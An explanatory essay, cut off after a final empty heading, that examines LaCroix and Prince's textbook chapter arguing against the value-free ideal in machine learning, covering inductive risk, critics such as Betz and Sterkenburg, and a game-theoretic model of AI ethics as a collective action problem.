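# Simon Prince and Travis LaCroix on the value-free ideal and the responsibility of AI researchers

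## The chapter, its authors and the value-free ideal

*Understanding Deep Learning* is a textbook by the computer scientist Simon J. D. Prince, published by MIT Press in December 2023. Most of the book explains how deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, works. *Deep Learning and Ethics*, its twenty-first and last chapter, is by Travis LaCroix and Prince. They first describe the harms that AI systems can cause and then argue that scientists "are not neutral actors". They conclude that responsible AI research is a collective action problem, in which all do best if all cooperate but each has an incentive not to. They argue mainly against the value-free ideal, the view that moral, personal, social and political values should stay out of gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. Philosophers and social scientists have debated that ideal for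 more than a century, and it still has able defenders.

### The textbook and its two authors

Prince left his post as a research director at RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, in 2021 to write the book, which has 540 pages and 275 figures. His earlier textbook, on computer vision, was for machine learning specialists. He wrote this one for economists, biologists and climate scientists as well, and he introduces neural networks after only eight pages of technical discussion. The ethics chapter comes after twenty chapters, mostly on models and training methods.

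The interviewer remarked that an ethics chapter is unusual in a book of this kind. Prince said he was "pretty intimidated" by the idea of writing one, but his editor encouraged him to expand on the subject, and he eventually brought in a philosopher, Travis LaCroix. Prince said that "essentially, he wrote the chapter", while Prince himself worked on making it accessible to engineers and fitting it to the rest of the book. The draft they circulated in June 2023 lists LaCroix first. The philosophical positions therefore originated with LaCroix, but Prince put his name to them. He also said in the interview that, beyond the usual topics, the chapter encourages engineers to be critical of the idea that science can be value-free.

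LaCroix has a background in both of the chapter's subjects, philosophy of science and AI. According to his Durham University staff profile, *Dr Travis LaCroix*, he completed his doctorate in the department of Logic and Philosophy of Science at the University of California, Irvine, in 2020, held a fellowship at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and taught at Dalhousie University before moving to Durham. Much of his research uses evolutionary game theory to study how norms and conventions arise.

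### The ideal and the neutrality thesis

LaCroix and Prince take their account of the ideal from *Scientific Objectivity* (2014), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the philosophers of science Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger. Reiss and Sprenger distinguish epistemic values, which people take to serve truth or knowledge, from non-epistemic values, which they call contextual. Epistemic values include accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Contextual values are moral, personal, social and political, such as justice or the protection of nature. No scientist can do without epistemic values. For example, someone fitting a curve to data often has to weigh the accuracy of a complicated curve that passes close to every point against the simplicity of one that misses some. Most philosophers regard such judgments as harmless. Under the value-free ideal, a scientist tries to minimise the influence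 of non-epistemic values only.

The value-neutrality thesis is the claim that scientists can, at least in principle, gather evidence and accept hypotheses without making non-epistemic value judgments. It differs from the value-free ideal, which concerns what scientists should do. Someone can accept the thesis and reject the ideal. For example, they might think a toxicologist could judge whether a chemical is safe without considering the people exposed to it, but that doing so would be wrong.

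The opposite combination matters more for the chapter. LaCroix and Prince write that the ideal "presupposes" the thesis, which suggests that refuting the thesis also refutes the ideal. In the 2020 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Objectivity*, Reiss and Sprenger require only that value-freedom be attainable "at least to some degree". Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, treats the ideal as a regulative principle in Kant's sense, a goal that scientists should try to approach whether or not they reach it.

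In *Sisyphean science*, Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga (2023) go further and concede that a wholly value-free science may be neither possible nor desirable, but they still hold that scientists should act as if science should be value-free. They want to remove the points in a chain of reasoning at which two people with the same evidence but different values would reach incompatible conclusions. Blinding, random assignment and further data remove some of these points, and each removal counts as progress even if nobody can remove them all. They compare this to disarmament, which is worth pursuing even though world peace may be out of reach. If they are right, a critic has to show not only that values always leave some trace in research, but also that reducing the trace does no good or that the drawbacks are too great.

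### Four stages of one project

Following the German sociologist Max Weber, Reiss and Sprenger distinguish four stages at which values can affect research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis as the answer, and applying the results. LaCroix and Prince adopt this list. An exercise at the end of their chapter is meant to make readers think about bias, but it illustrates the four stages equally well. In it, a university uses data on past students to build a model that predicts "student success", so that it can adjust its policies.

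The university first chooses a problem. It could ask which students are likely to drop out or which courses drive them away, and administrators will choose according to their interests and budget. The team then gathers evidence, choosing which years and departments to draw records from and how to treat students who transferred elsewhere. Next, it tests the model on students whose records were not used in training and decides whether to accept the hypothesis that the model can predict who will leave. Finally, the university applies the result. It might offer tutoring to the students the model flags, or it might quietly stop admitting applicants who resemble them.

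LaCroix and Prince call it "perhaps uncontroversial" that values play a significant part in the choice of problem and in the application, and Menon and Stegenga, on the other side of the debate, agree. Reiss and Sprenger even see some benefit when outside interests steer the choice of problems. Science may become shallower and advance more slowly in the long run, but researchers work on problems that people urgently need solved. The dispute is about the evidence and the hypothesis. A believer in the ideal would want the team to choose a sample because it represents the student body, not because it makes the university look good. The believer would also expect a team member who wants a tutoring programme to hold the model to the same standard as a colleague who thinks tutoring is a waste of money.

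Many complaints about AI research are therefore compatible with the ideal. LaCroix and Prince devote a case study to a 2018 model that purported to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They object, among other things, that the training images showed mostly white people and that the most obvious use of such a model is persecution. A defender of the ideal can accept both objections, because unrepresentative data are a fault by ordinary epistemic standards and persecution is a matter of how the model is applied.

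The word "success" is more awkward because the team may count graduation, grades or later earnings, and its choice will reflect what it thinks education is for. Menon and Stegenga discuss the same difficulty with measures of poverty. On their view, a researcher who measures absolute poverty and another who measures relative poverty do not contradict each other, so long as both treat these as separate concepts. By that standard, the team could stay within the ideal if it reported that its model predicts graduation within four years, but not if it reported only that the model predicts success, because that finding would include the team's own view of education without stating it.

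### The case for the ideal

Weber set out the basic idea in his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) summarise it in *Atomist or Holist?* as the view that science can find the best means to a given end, but only philosophy or religion can answer which ends to pursue. Later defenders have added reasons for scientists to respect that boundary.

The most familiar argument for the value-free ideal is that it protects against wishful thinking. Trofim Lysenko rejected Mendelian genetics in favour of a theory of inheritance that seemed to agree better with Soviet principles, which harmed Soviet genetics and agriculture. Menon and Stegenga add the example of primatology. Men dominated the field until the 1970s, and their assumptions led them to erroneous theories about the reproductive strategies of female primates. The philosopher Hugh Lacey warns that without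 the ideal we would lose "all prospects of gaining significant knowledge". Heather Douglas (2007) quotes this warning in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and disagrees with it. She expects that science would benefit, because scientists could discuss more openly what enters into their judgments. The historical cases do not settle this disagreement. Lysenko let doctrine overrule evidence, which critics of the ideal such as Douglas do not defend either. The primatology case might even support the philosopher Helen Longino's view that a community with many different values catches errors that a uniform one overlooks.

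Liam Kofi Bright (2017), in *Du Bois’ Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, reconstructs a different argument for the ideal, based on public trust, from the writings of W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and historian. Du Bois wanted his studies of black Americans to serve social reform, but he held that reform should be only the "mediate" aim of science, the reason a society pays for it. Truth alone should be the "immediate" aim, the one that motivates scientists as they work. He expected people in the South, black and white, to suspect that any study of race had some scheme behind it, such as deportation to Africa. Scientists under that suspicion would struggle to do their research, and politicians could not act on findings that voters disbelieved. Du Bois applied the rule to his own side as well, and told the American Negro Academy to exalt its people "by truth not by lies".

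Bright presents the argument without endorsing it. He finds that Du Bois never adequately justified the premise that the public distrusts scientists who have other motives. Menon and Stegenga likewise treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some societies but not others. Du Bois later had regrets. Faced with situations that "shrieked" for action, he compared himself to a builder who has to put a bridge across a stream before testing the materials.

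The argument from democracy needs no such premise about what the public thinks. Betz argues that political decisions draw on scientific findings, so if scientists' own moral views shape those findings, a few experts will set goals that democratic institutions ought to set. Citing Weber, he adds that private people also lose some autonomy when the findings they rely on in everyday life contain moral assumptions. Du Bois made a similar argument, though Bright reads it as more about knowledge than about rights. Du Bois believed that democracies decide well when a great many people interpret the facts through their own experience. In favour of votes for women, he wrote that "no man can know women's wants as well as women themselves". A scientist who filters findings by their likely effects substitutes one person's judgment for the judgment of all those people.

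Betz would have scientists state their uncertainty and let others decide what to do about it. The student model will flag some people who would have been fine and miss others who then leave. This is inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a conclusion that the evidence does not guarantee. Critics of the ideal base their best-known objection on it. If an analyst alone picks the cut-off, the analyst also decides how many needless warnings one rescued student is worth. An analyst following Betz would instead report the results for a range of cut-offs and let the university choose. Betz's own example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which in its guidance tells its authors to give a probability distribution where they have one and suggests weaker kinds of statement where they know less.

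Menon and Stegenga point out that the vaguer a report is, the less it helps anyone to act. Betz's argument also applies less to AI than to climate policy, because he has scientific advice to democratic governments in mind. When an engineer at a company leaves a value choice open, a manager or a customer makes it instead, and citizens may never hear of it.

### Algorithms as "just mathematics"

These defenders treat value-freedom as a goal for scientists. LaCroix and Prince also argue against a cruder belief, that machine learning is objective, and so already value-free, because algorithms are just mathematics. Menon and Stegenga consider the corresponding claim about science in general, that it is in fact value-free, and reject it as exceedingly naive.

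Someone who holds the ideal has good reason to ask how the records came about and to report more than one cut-off, whereas someone who trusts the student model because it consists of equations has no reason to do either. A reader can therefore give up the belief about mathematics and keep the ideal. LaCroix and Prince show that people's choices go into building an algorithm, but this so far refutes only the belief about mathematics.

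It is less clear how data scientists themselves divide. Greene and colleagues describe two camps in the dispute that followed when major AI conferences began to ask for ethics statements. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a "broader impact" section in 2020. One camp, which they call atomists, keeps facts and values apart. Atomists see themselves as puzzle solvers who report results for policy-makers to act on. They fear that values in research lead to wishful thinking and at worst to dogma, and they cite Galileo's forced recantation and Soviet science as examples. The other camp, the holists, thinks facts and values are inseparable and regards data scientists as stewards acting on behalf of society. Greene and colleagues give computer science, engineering and statistics as typical atomist backgrounds, and the humanities and law as typical holist ones.

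The atomists described by Greene and colleagues hold the value-free ideal along with several other beliefs. One is that technology is neutral, since a car, for example, can take a patient to hospital or run someone over. That belief is about how technology is applied, and a person can drop it and still hold the ideal. Greene and colleagues drew the two types from philosophical and historical sources and did not survey anyone. They place themselves at different points between the types and admit that the scheme hides people with less conventional views. LaCroix and Prince also give no figures when they call the belief about mathematics "widely-held", so we can only guess the size of either camp.

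## Are machine learning models value-laden?

To refute the value-free ideal itself, and not just the belief about mathematics, LaCroix and Prince must show that non-epistemic values enter the two disputed stages of research, gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. They try to do this in about a page and conclude that machine learning models are "deeply value-laden", meaning that the models depend on non-epistemic values. They leave some steps out, so the numbered premises below are a reconstruction. It separates three arguments that they combine, which differ considerably in strength.

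### Choosing which values to pursue

LaCroix and Prince begin with the standards by which machine learning researchers judge their own work.

1. Researchers judge machine learning work by values such as performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty, most of which count as epistemic.
2. They could have chosen a different set of values.
3. Choosing the set is itself a value-laden decision.
4. So even research that follows only epistemic values depends on non-epistemic ones.

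Prince and LaCroix take their evidence about researchers' standards from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022). The six researchers studied the 100 most-cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, over 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They started from a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them. Two people annotated 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of the labels, although on a stricter statistic their agreement about the values in each paper was only moderate.

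Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. By contrast, 68% did not mention any societal need, 17% mentioned one without explaining how the work would serve it, and only 15% gave some justification. One paper discussed possible negative effects, one more mentioned them, and the other 98 did neither.

All these papers predate the impact statements that NeurIPS introduced in 2020, so their figures describe the field before that change. The most useful newer count is in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025), which covers 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. In 12% of them, the main research question was about a societal issue, with no clear trend over the decade. The share was 8% for teams of computer scientists alone and 35% for teams that included social scientists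 or humanists. The 12% does not show a decline since Birhane's sample, because having a societal issue as the main question is a stricter test than mentioning one. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) classified 226,600 abstracts and likewise found that computer vision researchers stress performance, generalisability and novelty.

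The 68% and 98% figures give the argument little support, because defenders of the ideal already accept that values belong in choosing problems and applying results. Whether a project serves a societal need depends on the choice of problem, and its possible harms depend mostly on how it is applied. A less quoted finding of Birhane and colleagues is more relevant. The papers define performance as correctness averaged over individual cases, each with equal weight. Suppose that ten of a thousand test images show people in wheelchairs. A detector that misses all ten loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Whoever accepts the detector because of its average accuracy has decided, perhaps without noticing, how much those ten matter. A defender could answer that researchers should report accuracy for each group separately, which is good advice, but someone still has to choose the groups.

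It is also doubtful that most of the listed values are epistemic. A model is no more likely to be right because it is faster or newer. If efficiency is a practical value, researchers who choose models for their speed are using non-epistemic values directly, and LaCroix and Prince would not need the claim about choosing the set.

They cite Helen Longino for that claim, who argues that the traditional epistemic values are not purely epistemic. The main philosophical source for this part of the chapter is Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024). Johnson finds two arguments in Longino's work, one of which is about how scientists justify their choice of values. A traditional list includes consistency with accepted theories, whereas Longino's alternative list includes novelty. A feminist scientist may prefer novelty because accepted theories have helped to keep women out of view.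 A colleague who insists on consistency helps to preserve those theories, so politics bears on both choices. If the colleague replies that consistency is a better guide to truth, Johnson asks what justifies that reply, and expects either a regress or an appeal to social aims.

Johnson's other reading is that a value such as simplicity takes on the politics of the setting where people use it. Her example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not allowed for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and many were unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simple theories in a society that treats men as the standard case. But the recommended dose was wrong for women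 by ordinary epistemic standards, and a believer in the value-free ideal would have wanted the trials to test for that error. The case shows how easily a social assumption can pass for a harmless simplification, but it is weaker evidence that epistemic and non-epistemic values are inseparable.

### Kitcher and the truths people want

LaCroix and Prince give the philosopher Philip Kitcher one sentence, from which a short argument follows.

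1. Scientists do not typically care about truth itself, but pursue truths relevant to their goals and interests.
2. Those goals and interests are partly non-epistemic.
3. So non-epistemic values influence what scientists find out.

This is plausible. A street scene contains countless truths about shadows and paving stones, but a carmaker pays engineers to find out whether there is a person in it. The carmaker's interest determines only which question the engineers ask. The answer does not depend on who wants to know, and an engineer can look for it as impartially as the value-free ideal demands. Kitcher's point, at least in the form LaCroix and Prince give it, therefore concerns the choice of problem and does not bear on the disputed stages.

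### Inductive risk

Their strongest argument starts from the way models learn.

1. A machine learning model draws general conclusions from a finite set of training data, which covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs.
2. So any of its predictions can be wrong, however much data it has.
3. Anyone who accepts or rejects a prediction must therefore judge whether the risk of wrongly accepting it is lower than the risk of wrongly rejecting it.
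4. That judgment depends on non-epistemic values.
5. So machine learning models are deeply value-laden.

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version of this argument in 1953. Evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates this with a batch of ball bearings for roller skates and a batch of polio vaccine. Even if samples make it equally probable that each batch is good, one might accept the ball bearings and reject the vaccine. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000, adding that scientists speak with authority, so they have to consider what happens when other people rely on their mistakes.

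Johnson applies the argument to a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. She suggests that 75% accuracy would do for switching on office lights, while a self-driving car needs near perfection. The same contrast works for a single prediction. Suppose the detector gives a probability of 0.2 that a shape is a person. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and count a correct response as costing nothing. If p is the probability of a person, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

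p > F / (F + M).

In the office, wasting electricity might be as bad as leaving someone in the dark for a moment. The threshold is then 0.5, so at a probability of 0.2 the light stays off. In the car, suppose that hitting a person is 99 times worse than braking for nothing. The threshold is then 0.01, so at 0.2 the car brakes. With F set at 1, the expected loss is 0.8 for braking and 19.8 for driving on. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the decisions differ only because of how bad each error is. A threshold of 0.2 would mean that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

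Most of the steps hold up. The possible inputs outnumber any training set. Even a tiny image of 16 by 16 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10^77 possible versions. LaCroix and Prince exaggerate when they write that models are constrained "only" at the training points, because a network's design and training method also limit what it can do elsewhere. Errors are still possible, though. The step about comparing risks is correct if "risk" means the severity of an error multiplied by its probability, but not if it means severity alone. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the system should act only when the probability is above one third. At 0.2 it should do nothing, although a miss would be the worse mistake. In the case of the car, it is hard to see how anyone could compare an injured pedestrian with a needless stop on epistemic grounds.

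The remaining step in the argument is from the judgment about a prediction to the model. The detector gave the same number in the office and in the car.

### Leaving the decision to others

Philosophers usually credit Jeffrey with the reply that builds on this gap. He suggests that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. Rudner's argument assumes that scientists accept hypotheses, but they often cannot know how serious a mistake would be. The hypothesis that a vaccine is free of live virus does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and a scientific law may bear on countless decisions with different stakes. On this view, the engineer reports 0.2 and lets the building manager and the carmaker set their own thresholds, much as Betz would have scientists report their uncertainty to policy-makers. Jeffrey did not think this "a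 fully satisfactory position", but presented it as what follows from Rudner's argument if one drops the assumption that scientists accept hypotheses.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.2 is the right degree of confidence, and that this hypothesis can be wrong too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. Critics such as the philosopher Daniel Steel reply that real scientists are not the ideal reasoners this answer requires. Johnson concedes that a computer might come closer to the ideal than a person does, and leaves the question open. But Rudner's point is a good one for engineers, because someone has to decide when they have checked the detector's probabilities enough to release it. It would be reasonable to check for longer if the detector is going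 into a car.

Johnson also doubts that people who receive a probability treat it as mere information. American courts use a program called COMPAS to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Officially, the score is only an assessment, and the judge decides. Yet Johnson cites studies in which such scores swayed judges, often widening disparities in sentencing. She also argues that most machine learning systems do more than report probabilities. They sort, label and act, and a self-driving car has no time to refer a probability of 0.2 to anyone. This second argument refutes the claim that working systems are value-free, but a component inside them could still be value-free.

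### Sterkenburg's objection

In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Tom Sterkenburg quotes the claim in Prince's textbook that "the use of inductive inference implies that machine learning models are deeply value-laden". He takes it as a sign that a philosophical lesson has reached engineers too early. He mainly criticises Johnson's argument from underdetermination, the fact that any finite set of data fits more than one general conclusion. Something besides the data has to favour one conclusion over the rest, and Johnson holds that whatever does so brings in non-epistemic values.

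Sterkenburg replies that beliefs about the subject matter can fill the gap. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. They designed it on the assumption that a feature detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts. That is a claim about what images are like, and they had an epistemic reason to build it in. David Hume's sceptical view that nothing ultimately justifies such assumptions would not help Johnson, because moral and political values cannot justify them either.

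Sterkenburg also finds epistemic justifications for general learning rules. One basic rule is to pick, from a fixed class of models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Theorists have proved that if the class is simple enough and the sample large enough, this rule will very probably pick a model nearly as accurate as the best in the class. The proof assumes that training examples and future cases come independently from the same source, but that source can be anything. It does not guarantee that the best model in the class is good. "No free lunch" theorems show that no learning method does well in every possible situation, so engineers still need assumptions about the problem.

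Sterkenburg thinks that non-epistemic judgments are inevitable in machine learning practice. LeCun's team, for example, measured errors by squared differences instead of counting mistakes because their training method needs a function with well-behaved derivatives. Theorists assume independent examples partly because it makes the mathematics convenient. The evidence did not force either choice. Sterkenburg thinks social and ethical judgments plausibly play a part too, since choices made at different stages of a project affect one another. He leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as ethical and social values. If it does, "value-laden" may mean no more than that an engineer chose a function for its derivatives, which is far from what most readers of an ethics chapter would take it to mean.

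The objection is stronger against the quoted sentence than against the reasoning behind it. LaCroix and Prince base that sentence on inductive risk, which Sterkenburg sets aside but describes as generally considered the strongest argument of this kind. Inductive inference alone does not imply value-ladenness, but it comes much closer when combined with a decision that can hurt someone.

### From effects to values, and from predictions to models

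LaCroix and Prince add that models would have no application if they were not value-laden, and that "it is precisely because they are value-laden that they are useful". They also say that algorithms which rank, filter and label have effects in the real world. Johnson ends her paper similarly. But a thermometer is useful too, and its reading may decide whether a child goes to hospital, though the reading does not depend on anyone's concern for the child. People's values explain why they want the reading and what they do with it.

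Sterkenburg borrows the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between values causing a choice, a choice affecting things people value, and values being reasons for a choice. Ward considers the two causal claims trivial where mistakes have practical consequences. Some interest lies behind every project, and risky decisions obviously affect people. The value-free ideal is threatened only if values are among the reasons for accepting a result. LaCroix and Prince infer value-ladenness from usefulness and effects, which treats the trivial claims as though they established the contested one.

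They also infer too quickly that models are value-laden because predictions are, though they could have justified much of this step. Engineers can account for how serious each kind of error is during training instead of when setting the threshold. If they penalise a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, then under a standard training objective a shape with a 0.2 probability of being a person would ideally receive a score of about 0.96. The judgment about pedestrians then shapes the numbers inside the network, and the score is no longer a plain estimate of probability. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Koray Karaca, who thinks that social values enter the construction of such models mainly through this kind of training.

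Fairness is another case. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Researchers then proved that, except in trivial cases, a risk score cannot be equally accurate for two groups and also give them equal rates of false positives and false negatives. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and they cannot derive the choice from mathematics. LaCroix and Prince mention this result earlier, when discussing bias, but do not use it against the value-free ideal, though it would have supported their case better than the remark about usefulness. Both cases show that values enter particular models through particular choices, but not that every model is value-laden because it learns from data.

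### The new demarcation problem

Even if LaCroix and Prince are right that most of the systems people use are value-laden, they give no rule for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable uses of values. Suppose one engineer sets the car's threshold at 0.01 to protect pedestrians, and another lowers the detector's reported probabilities because a client wants fewer stops. Both have let non-epistemic values into their work, but almost everyone would approve of the first engineer's choice and condemn the second's.

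Philosophers of science now spend much of their effort on this question. In *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* (2025), Kevin Elliott describes rejection of the ideal as the dominant position in the field. In *The new demarcation problem* (2022), Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt urge their colleagues to stop debating the ideal and work out which influences of values are legitimate. They call this task the new demarcation problem, after the older problem of telling science from non-science. Resnik and Elliott try to apply lessons from the older problem to the new one in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem* (2023).

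One prominent proposal is that scientists should align their value judgments with values the public has democratically endorsed. The engineer would then try to find out how many needless stops the public thinks one avoided collision is worth. This partly answers Betz's worry about experts setting society's goals, although Betz would have scientists leave the judgment open rather than apply the public's values. *Managing Values in Science* (2026) objects to applying the proposal systematically, because if researchers always defer to the values people already hold, science becomes less able to help the public revise and improve them. Its alternative, "Systematic Value Pluralism", is meant to secure legitimacy and public trust without that loss. This pluralism may suit a research community better than a single product, since a car needs one threshold however many values its designers consider.

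## Why the chapter calls responsible research a collective action problem

After arguing that researchers' values affect their work, LaCroix and Prince address a common excuse. Students and professionals may think their work is too far from the real world, or too small a part of a larger project, for their actions to make a difference. LaCroix and Prince call this a mistake, because researchers often choose their projects, their employers, the knowledge they seek, the people they associate with and how they communicate. They accept that no computer scientist controls every ethical issue, but say this does not free researchers of responsibility for the possible misuse of what they build.

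They then explain why people who have these choices may still choose badly. They argue that acting responsibly is often a social dilemma, or collective action problem, because cooperating may not benefit the individual. For example, a lab that spends three months testing a model for bias may lose customers to a lab that skips the tests, although neither would lose customers to the other if both tested. LaCroix and Prince make this argument in two short paragraphs, without a formal model. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) had already built one in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, which the chapter's introduction cites as a reason to doubt that voluntary ethics principles work.

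### How cooperation spreads or dies out

LaCroix and Mohseni study soft law, meaning guidelines and agreements that are not legally binding. They use evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies become more or less common as people copy those who do well. They model 100 AI researchers in randomly formed groups of size N, such as labs or university departments. Each researcher starts with an endowment, here worth 1, and either cooperates by following a proposed ethical norm or defects by ignoring it. Cooperators give up a fraction c of their endowment, which might represent time spent on extra precautions or a lucrative contract turned down.

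The agreement succeeds in a group if at least a share p* of the members cooperate. If p* is 0.5, a group of five needs three cooperators. If the group falls short, then with probability r every member loses a fraction m of the endowment, including those who cooperated. The researchers' perceived risk of bad consequences is r, and the perceived magnitude of those consequences is m. Only the product rm affects the expected payoffs, so an unlikely large loss can motivate people as much as a likely small one.

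Strategies spread by imitation. At each step one randomly chosen researcher compares strategies with another and may copy the other's. The chance of copying is 0.5 if the two strategies pay the same on average. With the settings that LaCroix and Mohseni use, it rises to about 0.62 if the other strategy pays 0.1 more. People therefore sometimes copy a worse strategy, and they also switch at random now and then. Because of this randomness, LaCroix and Mohseni look both at the direction in which imitation pushes the population and at where it spends most of its time in the long run. They describe four outcomes:

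1. Universal defection is the only stable state.
2. Universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable, but the population spends most of its time near universal defection.
3. The same two states are stable, but the population spends most of its time near the mixture.
4. Universal cooperation is the only stable state, which is rare.

### When cooperating pays

A simple condition for when it pays to cooperate follows from these payoffs, though LaCroix and Mohseni do not state it in this form. Let n* be the number of cooperators a group needs. A cooperator always pays c, but changes the outcome only if exactly n* − 1 of the other members cooperate. With fewer, the group fails anyway, and with more it succeeds anyway. In the decisive case, one more cooperator saves each member an expected loss of rm. So cooperating pays when

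rm × P(exactly n* − 1 of the other N − 1 members cooperate) > c.

If a share x of the population cooperates and groups form at random, that probability is

C(N − 1, n* − 1) × x^(n* − 1) × (1 − x)^(N − n*),

where C(N − 1, n* − 1) is the number of ways to pick n* − 1 people from N − 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that p* is 0.5, rm is 0.5 and c is 0.1. Everyone ends up with 0.9 if all cooperate and can expect only 0.5 if all defect, so everyone would prefer universal cooperation. The table shows whether an individual gains by cooperating.

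| Group size N | Cooperators needed | Share cooperating | Chance of being decisive | Expected gain, before cost | Worth a cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.188 | Yes |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.176 | 0.088 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 10% | 0.049 | 0.024 | No |

In a group of twenty, cooperating would not be worthwhile, whatever share of the population cooperated, because the expected gain never rises above about 0.09. In a group of five, cooperating is worthwhile only while between 24% and 76% of the population cooperates. Below 24%, the needed partners are too rare, and imitation tends to lead the population to universal defection. Above 76%, most groups succeed anyway, so individuals do better by defecting. A population that starts above 24% therefore tends to settle near 76%. Two research communities with the same incentives could end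 up with very different levels of cooperation because they started at different levels.

The advantage of cooperating sometimes rises as groups grow, although LaCroix and Mohseni state that it always falls. When 10% of the population cooperates, the expected gain is 0.09 in a group of three and 0.12 in a group of four. Both groups need two cooperators, and a member of the larger group has more colleagues who might be the second cooperator. The four outcomes also don't cover every case. With the numbers above, a population in groups of two has only one stable state, in which 80% cooperate.

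The same arithmetic applies to the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. When half the population cooperates, a cooperator in a group of twenty has less than a one in five chance of being decisive. But a decisive cooperator saves all twenty members an expected 0.5 each, so the expected gain to the group is about 1.76, more than seventeen times the cost. A researcher in this position can correctly say that cooperating is not in their own interest, but not that it makes no difference. If only 10% of the population cooperates, though, the chance of being decisive falls to about 3 in 100,000, and the excuse is close to true. LaCroix and Prince reject the excuse without distinguishing these situations.

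### Five morals

LaCroix and Mohseni draw five morals for people who write ethics guidelines:

1. Lower the cost of cooperating.
2. Aim agreements at small, decentralised groups, such as single labs or professional organisations.
3. Make participation voluntary, so that willing cooperators can find one another.
4. Estimate the risks and consequences of failure accurately.
5. Avoid combining many proposals in one agreement, since people who would accept any one demand may not accept them all.

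The advice on cost and group size comes from the simulations. The simulated researchers never choose their groups, so the advice on voluntary participation rests instead on the more general finding that cooperation does better when cooperators mostly meet each other. The advice against large packages follows from probability, since people cannot be more likely to follow a whole package than to follow its least popular part.

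When discussing the accuracy of risk estimates, LaCroix and Mohseni add that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them, because failing to cooperate when it matters does more harm than cooperating unnecessarily. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter, where LaCroix tells researchers not to overstate what machine learning systems can do. Frightening forecasts often depend on systems being very capable, and if the public catches researchers exaggerating, it may discount their next warning.

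The preference for small groups also has a limit. In the model, each group bears only its own losses, but a dangerous system released by one lab can harm people everywhere, so dividing the field into small groups would not reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. LaCroix and Mohseni face a similar difficulty with their own example, the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was drafting for its 193 member states. They concede that the members are "neither small nor decentralised", and suggest a common framework whose details each state fills in, somewhat like Canadian federalism.

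### Whose loss, and whose norm?

In a collective action problem, each person is tempted to do wrong, but all do best if all cooperate. The model meets the second condition because a group that fails shares the loss, but many of the harms that LaCroix and Prince describe fall on other people. The researchers who tried to infer sexual orientation from photographs gained publicity, while the danger of persecution fell on gay people in countries that criminalise them. Such researchers would not necessarily be better off if they all held back. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. It could become a dilemma among researchers if they cared enough about the victims, but that is a substantial assumption, and LaCroix and Prince do not defend it.

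Prince and LaCroix's claim that responsible research is a collective action problem fits better when the harm falls on the AI field itself. They mention that publishing language models' output online degrades the data for training future models. Each developer gains from its own model's popularity, but all of them share the degraded data, which makes it a commons, like a pasture that too many herds graze.

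The model also requires an agreed norm, because without one nobody could say who is cooperating. Yet LaCroix and Prince write that "one community's good is another's harm". They borrow an example from the researcher Ben Green of two projects that were both advertised as "AI for Social Good". One was meant to improve police accountability and alternatives to prison, and the other to increase security through predictive policing. An engineer who refuses to work on predictive policing follows one idea of the social good and violates another. LaCroix and Mohseni cite the same work by Green in a footnote on how hard it is to define a common good, and acknowledge that AI researchers have reached no consensus on guidelines.

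The chapter's own case against the value-free ideal is a reason to expect less agreement. If judgments about acceptable risk depend on non-epistemic values, people with different values will also disagree about how bad a failure would be. In a group of five with half the population cooperating, cooperating is the better choice only for someone who puts rm above about 0.27, so two people can choose differently without either being selfish. Some apparent failures to cooperate may therefore be honest disagreements, which better incentives would suppress but not resolve.

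### Companies instead of researchers

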